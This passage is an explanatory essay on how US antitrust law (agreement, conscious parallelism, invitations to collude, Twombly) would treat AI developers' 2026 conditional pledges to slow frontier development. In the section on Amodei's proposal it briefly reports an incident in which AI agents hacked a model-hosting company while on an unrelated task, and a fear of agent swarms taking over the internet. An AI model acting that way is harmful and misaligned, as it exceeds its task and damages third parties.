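# Public promises to pause AI development "if others do" and the antitrust law of signaling, invitations to collude and parallel conduct

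## What antitrust law asks about a promise to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI systems that help to build their own successors. The company wrote that it would expect to "slow down or temporarily pause" if the other developers of the most capable models verifiably did the same. A conditional pledge is a public statement of this kind, in which a firm says it will slow or stop some activity if its competitors do too. In September the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly welcomed a similar proposal from Anthropic's chief executive. Within a week, subscribers to the four companies' chatbots sued them under US antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses.

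A firm may lawfully decide on its own to work more slowly, but two competitors that agree to do so may commit a felony. A conditional pledge lies somewhere between, because only one firm has spoken and nobody has signed anything, yet its rivals now know what they would have to do for that firm to hold back. Even the subscribers accept that a company may slow down alone and object only to the companies' agreeing to do it, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

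Anthropic explained in the essay that it attached a condition because one developer pausing immediately would mainly change who is in front. To achieve more, it said, several well-funded developers in several countries would need to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. Someone would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argued in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that the features that would make a pause work, namely commitments, notifications, verification and penalties for defection, would also prove an agreement among competitors and supply its terms.

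### Agreement and conscious parallelism

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Lawyers usually call all three "agreements". The Supreme Court long ago narrowed "every" to unreasonable restraints, and even an unreasonable restraint falls outside Section 1 if one firm imposes it alone. In *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. Twombly* (2007), Justice Souter wrote that the crucial question was whether the conduct came from independent decision or "from an agreement, tacit or express". The parties must also be separate firms, so a company cannot conspire with a subsidiary that it wholly owns. Section 2 covers firms acting alone, but it concerns monopolization, and a developer that pauses while its rivals advance is hardly monopolizing a market.

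An agreement in this sense does not have to be a contract. *Chapter IV. Restraints of Trade*, part of a legal reference work, quotes the courts' usual test, which is a unity of purpose, a common understanding or "a meeting of minds". Evidence of an agreement can be direct or circumstantial.

Two gas stations face each other across a road, and both sell gas at $3.50 a gallon. If the owners meet and settle on $3.70, they have made an express agreement, whether or not they write it down. Suppose instead that nobody saw them meet, but phone records show a call between them on Sunday night. At six on Monday, both stations raise their price to $3.70, though wholesale costs have not changed. A jury might infer an agreement from that. The call and the lack of a business reason for the increase are plus factors, which are facts beyond the parallel conduct that make an agreement more likely than independent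 choice.

Without the call, one owner raises the price from $3.50 to $3.70 and watches the station across the road. The second owner can see the new price from her own pumps. If she stays at $3.50, she will win customers for only a few hours, until the first owner comes back down. If she follows, both of them earn 20 cents more on each gallon, so she follows. Neither has promised anything, and either can cut the price again tomorrow. This is conscious parallelism, in which competitors act alike because each watches the others and anticipates their next moves. The Ohio Attorney General's *Competition Matters* uses posted gasoline prices to make the same point, that sellers don't form an agreement just by following one another's signs.

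"Tacit" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. Economists use "tacit collusion" for conscious parallelism, which is lawful in itself. The "tacit" agreement in Souter's sentence is a real agreement that the parties never put into words, and Section 1 covers it.

Drivers pay $3.70 whether or not the owners talked, so the law needs a reason to treat the two cases differently. Judge Richard Posner (2015) gave one in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*, a case about the price of text messages. A seller has to charge some price, and in a market with few sellers the most profitable one may be what its rivals already charge. If matching them were illegal, a seller could hardly know what price was safe, and courts would end up setting prices as regulators once did for public utilities. Even a newcomer would break the law by charging the going rate. Posner acknowledged that some experts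 disagree, including Louis Kaplow of Harvard Law School, who has argued that the Sherman Act should cover tacit collusion, though that is not current law.

Posner's defense does not cover conditional pledges. A firm may raise its price in the hope that others will follow, he wrote, "but without any communication with them on the subject". Suppose the first owner leaves the price at $3.50 and puts up a board reading "I will go to $3.70 if the station across the road does." The next morning both stations charge $3.70. The second owner never replied to the board, but the reference chapter on restraints of trade notes that courts may find a conspiracy where a firm does not formally accept a rival's invitation but then acts as if an arrangement were in place. The second owner will answer that she would have followed a higher price even without the board. Much of the case law on public signaling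 (telling competitors about one's future conduct in a way that helps them coordinate) concerns disputes like this.

Whether a promise counts as unilateral may also depend on small differences in wording. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. In an earlier article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead suggested that a bare promise to stop competing might count as unilateral. A promise to assist is different because the other project would presumably have to consent, and OpenAI says in the charter that it will work out the details in "case-by-case agreements".

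Conscious parallelism is also harder to sustain among AI developers than among gas stations, at least in work that stays inside the company. Gas stations can follow each other's prices without communicating because each sees the others' prices at once and can respond within hours. AI developers cannot see each other's training runs, which Anthropic called far easier to conceal than missile silos, and a developer that continues in secret may take the lead. Rivals who wanted to slow down together would probably have to talk and let each other verify the slowdown, and each of these steps would bring them closer to an agreement.

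### Why courts usually condemn limits on output

Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, a court must decide whether it restrains trade unreasonably. Under the per se rule, courts condemn a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices, rigging bids or dividing up markets, without letting the firms show that their prices were fair or their motives good. Output restraints, which limit how much firms make, sell or develop, usually get the same treatment, because a smaller supply raises prices just as a price agreement would. The Supreme Court explained in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in a passage that Felstead quotes, that for both price fixing and output limits "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high" that a case-by-case inquiry is not worthwhile.

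An agreement stays in this category even if it has a public purpose. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, gives an example in its guide *Price fixing*. Competing oil importers agreed to stop supplying lubricants to Puerto Rico to press the legislature to repeal an environmental fee, and the FTC challenged the agreement as a restriction of output.

Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which Justice Gorsuch (2021) applied to limits on benefits for college athletes in *NCAA v. Alston*. Hovenkamp (2021), commenting on that case, explained that the plaintiff must first prove harm to competition, and the defendants must then show a justification. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have served the same end. The Court also applied the rule of reason to the limit on televised football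 games in *Board of Regents*, because a sports league cannot exist without some agreements among its teams. It struck down the limit.

A joint slowdown in AI research may not count as an output restraint. Research cannot be counted in units the way oil is counted in barrels, and a slower training program need not reduce the supply of chatbots already on sale. However, the FTC's guide lists research and development plans, along with capacity, among the subjects that may draw scrutiny when competitors discuss them. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures the benefit of the rule of reason, but it excludes agreements that restrict output.

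Felstead thinks the antitrust risk depends largely on how a pause is designed. He considered a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause, and other developers would pause work on similar models. He sees little risk if each developer decides for itself under public pressure, but a formal pact among them could be held illegal per se. Separate contracts with a common auditor would be easier to defend, though one firm's failed test would still hold back another firm's product.

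A pause might be unlawful even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The defense must show a benefit to competition, and arguing that competition is too dangerous in a particular industry does not qualify. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside the market.

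### Section 5: a route without an agreement

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 provides a second route by banning "unfair methods of competition". According to the FTC's overview of the antitrust laws, that phrase covers every violation of the Sherman Act and also some harmful practices that do not fit the Sherman Act's categories. One of these is the invitation to collude, a proposal to a competitor to restrain competition, which the FTC treats as unlawful even if nobody accepts. The gas station's owner could therefore face FTC action over the board while the station across the road was still charging $3.50. The FTC's guide on price fixing describes a similar case, in which a firm may raise concerns by publicly offering to stop undercutting a competitor, or to charge more, "if its rival is willing to do the same".

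Section 5 has a wider reach but weaker sanctions. Only the FTC can bring a case under it, and the FTC cannot send anyone to prison. Many firms would rather settle than fight, and they can do so through a consent order, which binds them to stop the practice but doesn't require them to admit they broke the law. A consent order is therefore good evidence of what the FTC considers unlawful, but much weaker evidence of what a court would hold.

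### Who can sue, and how a case proceeds

Four kinds of plaintiff with different powers enforce these laws (FTC; Collins 2022, *Antitrust Law*, a Georgetown University course).

| Who acts | Under which law | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Sherman Act | Criminal penalties, injunctions |
| Federal Trade Commission | Section 5 of the FTC Act | Consent orders, cease-and-desist orders, in some circumstances injunctions |
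| State attorneys general | Federal and state antitrust law | Injunctions, damages on behalf of residents |
| Customers and other private parties | Federal and state antitrust law, but not Section 5 | Triple damages, injunctions |

The maximum criminal penalty is a $100 million fine for a corporation, and a $1 million fine and ten years in prison for an individual, though fines can go higher where the gain or loss was larger. Every violation of the Sherman Act is technically a felony, but an archived Justice Department manual, *Antitrust Statutes*, reserves prosecution for "naked" or per se offenses. Private parties bring most antitrust suits, in large part because they can recover triple damages. Federal assurances would not remove the risk for AI developers either, because a federal agency's decision not to act does not bind the states.

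A private case begins with a complaint. The defendants usually file a motion to dismiss, arguing that the facts alleged, even if true, do not amount to a legal claim. If the judge denies the motion, the case moves to discovery, in which the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. The defendants may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling that no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiffs on the evidence gathered. A case that survives this goes to trial, and the losing side can appeal.

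The text-messaging case went through most of these stages. AT&T, Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile together sold 90 percent of US text messaging, and each had raised the price of a single message to 20 cents while costs were falling. Customers sued in 2008. The trial judge refused to dismiss the suit, and an appeals court agreed in 2010, citing among other things the alleged exchange of price information through a trade association. Three years of discovery produced an email in which a T-Mobile employee called a price increase "colusive", but no evidence that the employee knew of any contact with the other carriers. Discovery also produced an AT&T executive's remark that "we all try not to surprise each other", but the price increases had come months apart. The judge granted summary judgment, and Posner's court affirmed in 2015 because the evidence was "equally consistent with independent parallel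 behavior".

The customers thus defeated the motion to dismiss but later lost the case. A refusal to dismiss means only that the accusation is plausible enough to investigate. It still matters a good deal to the defendants because, as Souter warned, discovery is so expensive that the prospect of it can push them to settle weak claims.

A court or agency reviewing a conditional pledge must first ask whether the firms made an agreement, in words or by conduct. It must also ask whether each firm had its own reason to act as it did, regardless of what its rivals did. Such a reason makes an agreement harder to infer, but it is no defense once a plaintiff has proved an agreement that falls under the per se rule. If there was no agreement, the court or agency must ask whether the pledge was unlawful by itself, as an invitation to collude.

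## The AI developers' pledges of 2026

The leading AI developers' statements about slowing down became more concrete over the summer of 2026. Anthropic made a conditional pledge in June, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a joint slowdown in September. By then OpenAI was already working with two rivals on safety.

### A promise in June and a petition in July

On June 4, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, through its in-house research group, the Anthropic Institute. The essay reported that by May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems. It said that AI able to design its own successors could arrive sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

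The pledge to slow down if rivals verifiably did so also required that developers around the world first have systems for checking on one another. Nobody had built such systems in June, so a rival could not have triggered the pledge by slowing down the next day. The wording, "we expect that we would", is also weaker than "we will". An analysis in Lawfare nevertheless read the sentence as a public statement that a leading company was prepared to halt its most lucrative work. Anthropic also announced that it would organize conversations on the subject in the coming months, with other AI companies among the participants.

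On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test models before release, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), the reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become binding.

On July 28, employees of several developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (the frontier means the most capable models). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing it. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier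 Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprinted the text and stressed that the signatories wanted to prepare a way to slow down and were not yet asking anyone to do so.

Employees who sign a petition usually cannot commit their employer, but Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed this one, and both companies endorsed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters on July 29 that the company had helped shape the wording. He had also discussed the "need to pace" AI with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). At least one signatory, Geoff Penington of OpenAI, remarked that coordinating a slowdown would come with antitrust issues, in a comment that thezvi reproduced.

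The petition itself carries little antitrust risk, because competitors may generally jointly ask the government for a measure, even one that would restrain competition. That protection would not cover a private arrangement among them to slow down while they wait for an answer.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

On Saturday, September 12, Amodei (2026) moved from preparing for a slowdown to calling for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for while working on an unrelated task. The agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.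 Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

Pacing, as Amodei defined it, would not mean halting the training of models. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. The plan had three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators, such as the research organization METR, continuing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this "unilaterally" and called on governments to require it of other developers.
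2. Developers in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination under the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support, so he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. According to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, the waiver would let competitors hold certain conversations about safety without requiring governments to take part. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

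One of Amodei's arguments for coordinated pacing is that it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This argument is awkward in antitrust terms, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to faster rivals, and antitrust law exists largely to preserve that risk.

Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". He called the embedded evaluators a great idea, said OpenAI would do the same and promised more details soon. He added that pacing had been a main topic of discussion inside OpenAI in recent weeks. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right." Constantin quoted both replies. Hassabis also welcomed the proposal.

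Altman set out OpenAI's position at greater length by September 14. Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards in that statement but insisted that pacing did not mean stopping. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. Altman also accepted that giving safety more weight would involve a tradeoff, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

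On September 15, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, told a briefing in Washington that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver and pointed to the airline industry, where companies have long helped one another on safety. Claims Journal reported his remarks in *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

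By Lehane's account, three of the companies were already in contact when their leaders began to answer one another in public, since "several weeks" before September 15 is earlier than Amodei's essay. But Lehane did not say that they had discussed how fast to develop AI. Airlines can warn each other about a faulty engine without agreeing on how many flights each will run. If the three companies exchanged only technical information about safety, Lehane may well have been right that they needed no waiver. Amodei's request makes more sense for the second step, in which competitors would discuss limits on progress.

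The contacts continued after September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing people familiar with the plan, that the three companies planned to create a safety standards body without government oversight. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Hassabis's July proposal had included federal oversight, which would have made the arrangement easier to defend. In a second essay in November, Amodei turned to legislation and also listed Anthropic's voluntary steps.

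### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

The developers had tied some of their plans to their rivals' conduct even before June. Each of the three largest has published a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what safeguards it will apply if a model has them.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar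 ones. It reasoned that some safeguards do little for society if only one company applies them.

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to hold back a model until it had adequate safeguards. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended to the whole industry. The company would now hold back if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

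In its clause, OpenAI warned that it might do less if its rivals did less, whereas Anthropic's June pledge was an offer to do more if others did. The warning is easier to reconcile with antitrust law, which allows a company to compete harder when its rivals do. Rivals might read Google DeepMind's clause as a similar warning, or as an assurance that the company will keep its safeguards if others adopt them too.

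The companies wrote these clauses to explain their safety policies to the public, and did not ask competitors to limit their output in any of them. The clauses alone would be weak evidence of an agreement, but a plaintiff could use them to show that each developer already made some decisions by watching the others.

### Four kinds of statement

The statements of 2026 fall into four kinds, each of which raises a different legal question.

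| Kind of statement | Examples | Legal question |
|---|---|---|
| A firm's own plan, for its own reasons | Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators; Altman's refusal to wait for legislation | Would the firm have done this whatever its rivals did? |
| A conditional promise | Anthropic's June pledge | Does it help rivals to coordinate? |
| A proposal to rivals | The second step of Amodei's plan | Is it an invitation to collude? |
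| A reply that could be read as acceptance | Altman's and Musk's posts of September 12 | Does it complete an agreement? |

Some statements belong in more than one row. Amodei's essay, for example, contains a plan for Anthropic to carry out alone, followed by a proposal that would require several companies to act together. The request for a waiver suggests that Amodei did not think the companies had an agreement yet and wanted permission before they discussed one. But according to Stan, the subscribers who sued the four companies cite the request in their complaint as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait as proof of intent.

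Altman's reply is just as hard to classify. "I agree" sounds like acceptance, but he promised to match the access for evaluators, which belongs to the first step and does not limit what either company develops. On the other hand, Amodei described the evaluators as the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, so by matching that access OpenAI would help build the monitoring that a joint slowdown needs.

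Musk's post does not commit SpaceXAI to any specific action. He could have meant that Amodei is right about the danger, the remedy or both. Neither his post nor Altman's short reply set a rate of progress, a starting date or a trigger for slowing down. By the standard Anthropic had set in June for a credible pause, the exchange of September 12 lacked most of the terms of a workable one, but an agreement need not be a complete contract.

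Evidence also suggests that OpenAI had reached its view before Amodei's essay appeared. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, reported on its calls for a slowdown on September 9, and Altman's remarks to reporters in July also fit this timing. A company that repeats its existing position has not necessarily accepted anything, although the July petition shows that the developers had not formed their positions in isolation from each other.

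Lehane's remarks fit none of the four kinds because they described contacts that had already taken place. They may be the most useful to a plaintiff, who could ask in discovery for the records of those weeks. The employees' petition also falls outside the table because its signatories addressed it to the government.

### When would a developer slow down anyway?

A reply looks less like acceptance if the company would have slowed down without the proposal. Whether it would have done so depends on what it stands to lose, as a simple example shows. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. The numbers are what each developer gains.

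| | B races | B slows down |
|---|---|---|
| A races | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 0 |
| A slows down | A gets 0, B gets 4 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing down, so A does better by racing. If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down, so A still does better by racing. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios described the AI companies' position in those terms in July.

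The same table could describe two gas stations, with "slow down" standing for a high price and "race" for a low one. Antitrust law aims to keep the gas stations at 2 each because their customers, who are not in the table, get cheaper gas. Supporters of an AI slowdown would reply that the table also leaves out everyone a reckless race might harm.

Now suppose A promises to slow down if B does, and to race if B races. B can no longer get 4. It gets 2 if it races, because A races too, and 3 if it slows down, because A does the same, so B slows down.

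The promise works only if A has a good chance of noticing when B cheats. Let *p* be the probability that A detects B racing in secret and races in response. B then gets 2 with probability *p* and 4 otherwise, for an average of 4 − 2*p*. Slowing down would get B 3, so cheating is worse for B only if *p* is greater than one half. With a 30 percent chance of detection, cheating gets B an average of 3.4 and the promise fails. With an 80 percent chance, the average falls to 2.4 and B slows down. B must also be able to check on A, because A could get 4 by breaking its promise once B has slowed down. The word "verifiable" is therefore important to Anthropic's pledge.

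In the second version of the example, racing is also dangerous for the company that does it. Each developer expects accidents and legal liability to reduce every payoff from racing by 3.

| | B races | B slows down |
|---|---|---|
| A races | A gets −1, B gets −1 | A gets 1, B gets 0 |
| A slows down | A gets 0, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B races, A loses 1 by racing and breaks even by slowing down. If B slows down, A gets 1 by racing and 3 by slowing down. A is better off slowing down in both cases, and so is B. Neither needs a promise from the other, or even to know what the other is doing.

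In both versions, an outsider would see two developers slow down at about the same time. In the first, a developer that slows down acts against its own interest unless it can count on its rival to do the same. Courts treat such action against self-interest as a plus factor, so the slowdown suggests coordination. In the second, each developer has enough reason of its own to slow down, so the slowdown suggests independent choice.

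An intermediate case is harder to judge. Suppose racing lowers each developer's payoff by only 1.5. If its rival races, A gets 0.5 by racing and 0 by slowing down, so it races. If its rival slows down, A gets 2.5 by racing and 3 by slowing down, so it slows down too. Each developer wants to do whatever the other does, and both prefer slowing down together to racing each other. A credible public statement might be enough to get both to slow down, without penalties or inspections, since neither would gain by cheating. The result would look much like lawful conscious parallelism, except that one competitor had told the other what it was going to do.

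A court has to infer these numbers from evidence. Some of what the developers said fits the second table. Amodei argued that every developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman maintained that safety, not business pressure, must determine OpenAI's speed. According to thezvi, he also said on a podcast that OpenAI had at least partly halted its work to deal with its problems. But a disaster that mainly hurts other people would change a company's payoffs only if the company expected to pay for the damage or its leaders cared enough to give up profit.

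Other statements fit the first table better. The July signatories wrote that competitive pressure kept each company from slowing down alone, much as Anthropic had argued in June. Developers use this argument to explain why they need coordination, but in court it would make it harder to show that each company slowed down for its own reasons. Any internal estimates of accident costs and liability that the companies wrote before the September exchange would be better evidence of those reasons than either set of public statements.

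## Bell Atlantic v. Twombly: parallel restraint without an agreement

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled against customers who had sued four telephone companies for staying out of one another's territories. The customers had no direct evidence of an agreement, but they had a public remark by one of the chief executives. The suit ended before anyone had to explain that remark under oath. Any plaintiff who claims that competitors held back together must now first meet the standard the Court set in this case.

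### The telephone companies and the remark

After the breakup of AT&T in 1984, seven regional monopolies provided local telephone service. In 1996 Congress opened their markets to competition. It required each company to share its network with newcomers, partly at wholesale rates, and allowed each to compete in its neighbors' territories. By the time of the suit, mergers had reduced the seven to four: BellSouth, Qwest, SBC and Verizon, the successor to Bell Atlantic. The plaintiffs alleged that these four provided 90 percent or more of local service in the 48 contiguous states.

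William Twombly and Lawrence Marcus sued on behalf of nearly everyone who had subscribed to local telephone or high-speed internet service since then. They alleged that the four companies had conspired to keep newcomers out by giving them inferior connections, overcharging them and undermining their relations with customers. They also alleged that the four had agreed not to compete with one another, pointing out that none had seriously tried to enter a neighbor's territory.

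The plaintiffs inferred both agreements mainly from the companies' conduct. They also quoted an October 2002 Chicago Tribune article in which Richard Notebaert, the chief executive of Qwest, said that competing in another regional company's territory "might be a good way to turn a quick dollar but that doesn't make ...".

The trial judge dismissed the suit because each company had its own reasons to defend its territory. An appeals court revived it, holding that plaintiffs did not have to allege plus factors and that a judge could dismiss only if no set of facts could show collusion. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court 7–2.

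### What "plausible" means

Souter wrote for the majority that, to survive a motion to dismiss, plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. Facts that are merely consistent with an agreement are not enough, because lawful competitors' ordinary conduct is usually consistent with one too. The two gas stations' matching prices are consistent with an agreement, but only the Sunday night phone call between the owners begins to suggest one.

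To be plausible, a complaint needs only enough facts "to raise a reasonable expectation that discovery will reveal evidence of illegal agreement". The claim need not be probable, and the case may go ahead even if the judge doubts that the plaintiff can prove the alleged facts. The Court confirmed in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) that this standard covers all civil cases, as the law firm Duane Morris explained in *Supreme Court Confirms Application of Twombly to All Civil Cases* (2009).

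But a judge does not have to accept a plaintiff's legal conclusions. The subscribers had stated that the companies "have agreed not to compete with one another". Souter read this as a conclusion drawn from the parallel conduct and gave it no weight. The subscribers had alleged a violation spanning seven years but had not identified a time, place or person involved in making the agreement.

The complaint then depended on the companies' parallel conduct. Souter thought any company would resist a law that made it sell to its competitors at wholesale rates. The subscribers replied that the companies needed to act together, because a newcomer's success in one company's territory would have shown what newcomers could achieve in the others. But each company would have tried to keep newcomers out whatever the others did, much as each developer in the second payoff table slows down whatever its rival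 does.

The companies' failure to enter each other's territories was harder to explain, since the subscribers alleged that the companies had passed up attractive opportunities. Souter pointed to their history as government-sanctioned monopolies and reasoned that they were probably "sitting tight, expecting their neighbors to do the same thing". This fairly describes conscious parallelism, and the Court treated it as an innocent explanation. Souter added that in an industry without such a history and with low barriers to entry, the same pattern "could very well signify illegal agreement".

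The telephone companies only had to explain why they had not started to compete. Firms that have competed hard for years and then all slow down must explain why they changed, and habit would not explain that change. They would need another reason that applied to each of them separately, such as a newly discovered danger.

### Two readings of one sentence

Souter addressed Notebaert's remark in a footnote, writing that the trial judge was entitled to read the full articles that the subscribers had quoted. Notebaert had also told the newspaper that entering new markets on the terms available to newcomers would not be "a sustainable economic model", and that the pricing was "just . . . nuts". In a second article that December, he called it "unwise" to base a business plan on privileges that regulators might change. Together, these remarks suggest that Notebaert expected losses to follow the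 quick dollar.

Justice Stevens, dissenting with Justice Ginsburg, thought it at least as plausible that Notebaert meant Qwest would profit from competing but he had agreed with the other companies not to. A coalition of competing telephone companies in Illinois had called the remark evidence of potential collusion, and members of Congress had asked the Justice Department to investigate the companies' failure to compete. Stevens objected that the majority had resolved an ambiguity in the defendants' favor by comparing newspaper quotations, even though "no one would know better what Notebaert meant than Notebaert himself".

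Stevens would have made the companies answer the charge and let the subscribers question Notebaert and at least one responsible executive from each of the other companies, but he would not have let them search the companies' files at will. Souter doubted that judges could keep discovery within such limits. He thought it would be a sprawling and expensive task to decide whether unnamed employees of four huge companies had made an agreement at some point in seven years.

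Stevens had the better argument about the remark, because "right" is an odd word for a bad investment and judges are supposed to read ambiguous allegations in the plaintiff's favor. But Notebaert had not mentioned a promise or said what Qwest would do if its neighbors acted differently. A firm that makes a conditional pledge does announce that its conduct will depend on its rivals', though the pledge does not show that any rival accepted.

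The footnote also means that if a plaintiff quotes one line from an executive's essay or interview, the judge may read the rest, including any independent reasons the firm gave for holding back.

### The rule before 2007

Souter relied on a rule from the Supreme Court's 1954 decision in *Theatre Enterprises, Inc. v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp.* The plaintiff owned the Crest, a modern movie theater in a shopping district about six miles from downtown Baltimore. The Crest's president asked each of the big film distributors separately for the right to show new films first. All refused and kept their first showings for eight downtown theaters.

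The distributors gave much the same reasons. They maintained that the Crest had less than a tenth of the reach of a downtown theater, and that opening a film downtown brought more publicity, which helped it earn more in later showings. Two of the distributors had a further motive, because they owned three of the downtown theaters. The same companies had taken part in an earlier conspiracy to control film showings in many parts of the country.

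A jury found for the distributors. The Crest's owner argued on appeal that the uniform refusals, together with the earlier conspiracy, proved an agreement so clearly that the judge should not have left the question to the jury. The Supreme Court disagreed. It said that a jury may infer an agreement from parallel behavior, but that the Court had never held that such behavior "conclusively establishes agreement" or is an offense in itself.

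The Crest's owner got a trial in *Theatre Enterprises*, and the Court held only that parallel conduct does not compel a verdict for the plaintiff. *Twombly* goes further and allows a judge to dismiss a case that rests on parallel conduct before the defendants have answered.

The Supreme Court gave the standard description of conscious parallelism in *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993). Liggett, which sold generic cigarettes, accused Brown & Williamson of selling its own generics below cost to pressure Liggett into raising its prices, so that all the big tobacco companies could keep charging high prices for branded cigarettes without agreeing to do so. The Court called this kind of tacit collusion a process "not in itself unlawful". Liggett had sued under a price discrimination statute rather than Section 1, but Souter later quoted the phrase as a statement of Section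 1 law.

Liggett lost, partly because the Court doubted that the scheme could work. Brown & Williamson had only 11 to 12 percent of the market, so to break even it needed the industry as a whole to gain about nine dollars for every dollar it lost on cheap cigarettes. The companies would also have had to coordinate through "uncertain and ambiguous signals", which rivals could easily misread, especially in changing or unprecedented circumstances. A firm that publishes the terms on which it will hold back removes some of that uncertainty, which makes tacit coordination more feasible and also gives a plaintiff a statement to quote.

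### Turner and Posner

The courts' tolerance of conscious parallelism owes much to Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor and economist who later headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. In a 1962 article that Souter quoted, Turner argued that "mere interdependence of basic price decisions is not conspiracy". A seller who has two rivals and considers how they will respond to a price cut is behaving as rationally as one who has two hundred rivals and can ignore their responses.

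Turner also saw no workable remedy. A judge can order two competitors to stop meeting, but cannot sensibly order a firm to ignore its competitors when it sets prices, because enforcing that order would require the judge to decide what the price should be. If customers fared badly in a market with few sellers, Turner preferred to change the market, if necessary by breaking up the firms.

Posner disagreed in a 1969 article, written when he was a law professor. He argued that each seller in such a market chooses to keep its price high because it expects the others to do so, and that high prices do not arise automatically. The seller that first raises its price is in effect making an offer, which its rivals accept by raising theirs. Posner thought Section 1 could cover such an understanding even if the sellers never spoke, and that heavy enough penalties would make the understanding unprofitable.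 A firm could comply by no longer trying to keep prices above the competitive level.

The courts followed Turner. Posner himself made one of Turner's main points in the 2015 text-messaging case, warning that a ban on tacit collusion would turn judges into price regulators.

Turner's objection is weaker against a conditional pledge than against parallel pricing, because a judge can order a firm to stop publishing offers to its rivals even if the judge cannot order it to ignore them. The firm would remain free to watch its rivals and slow down when they do. Posner's account also fits a pledge more easily than a price increase, because the pledge states the offer that he had to infer from the price increase.

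### Kendall and the five questions

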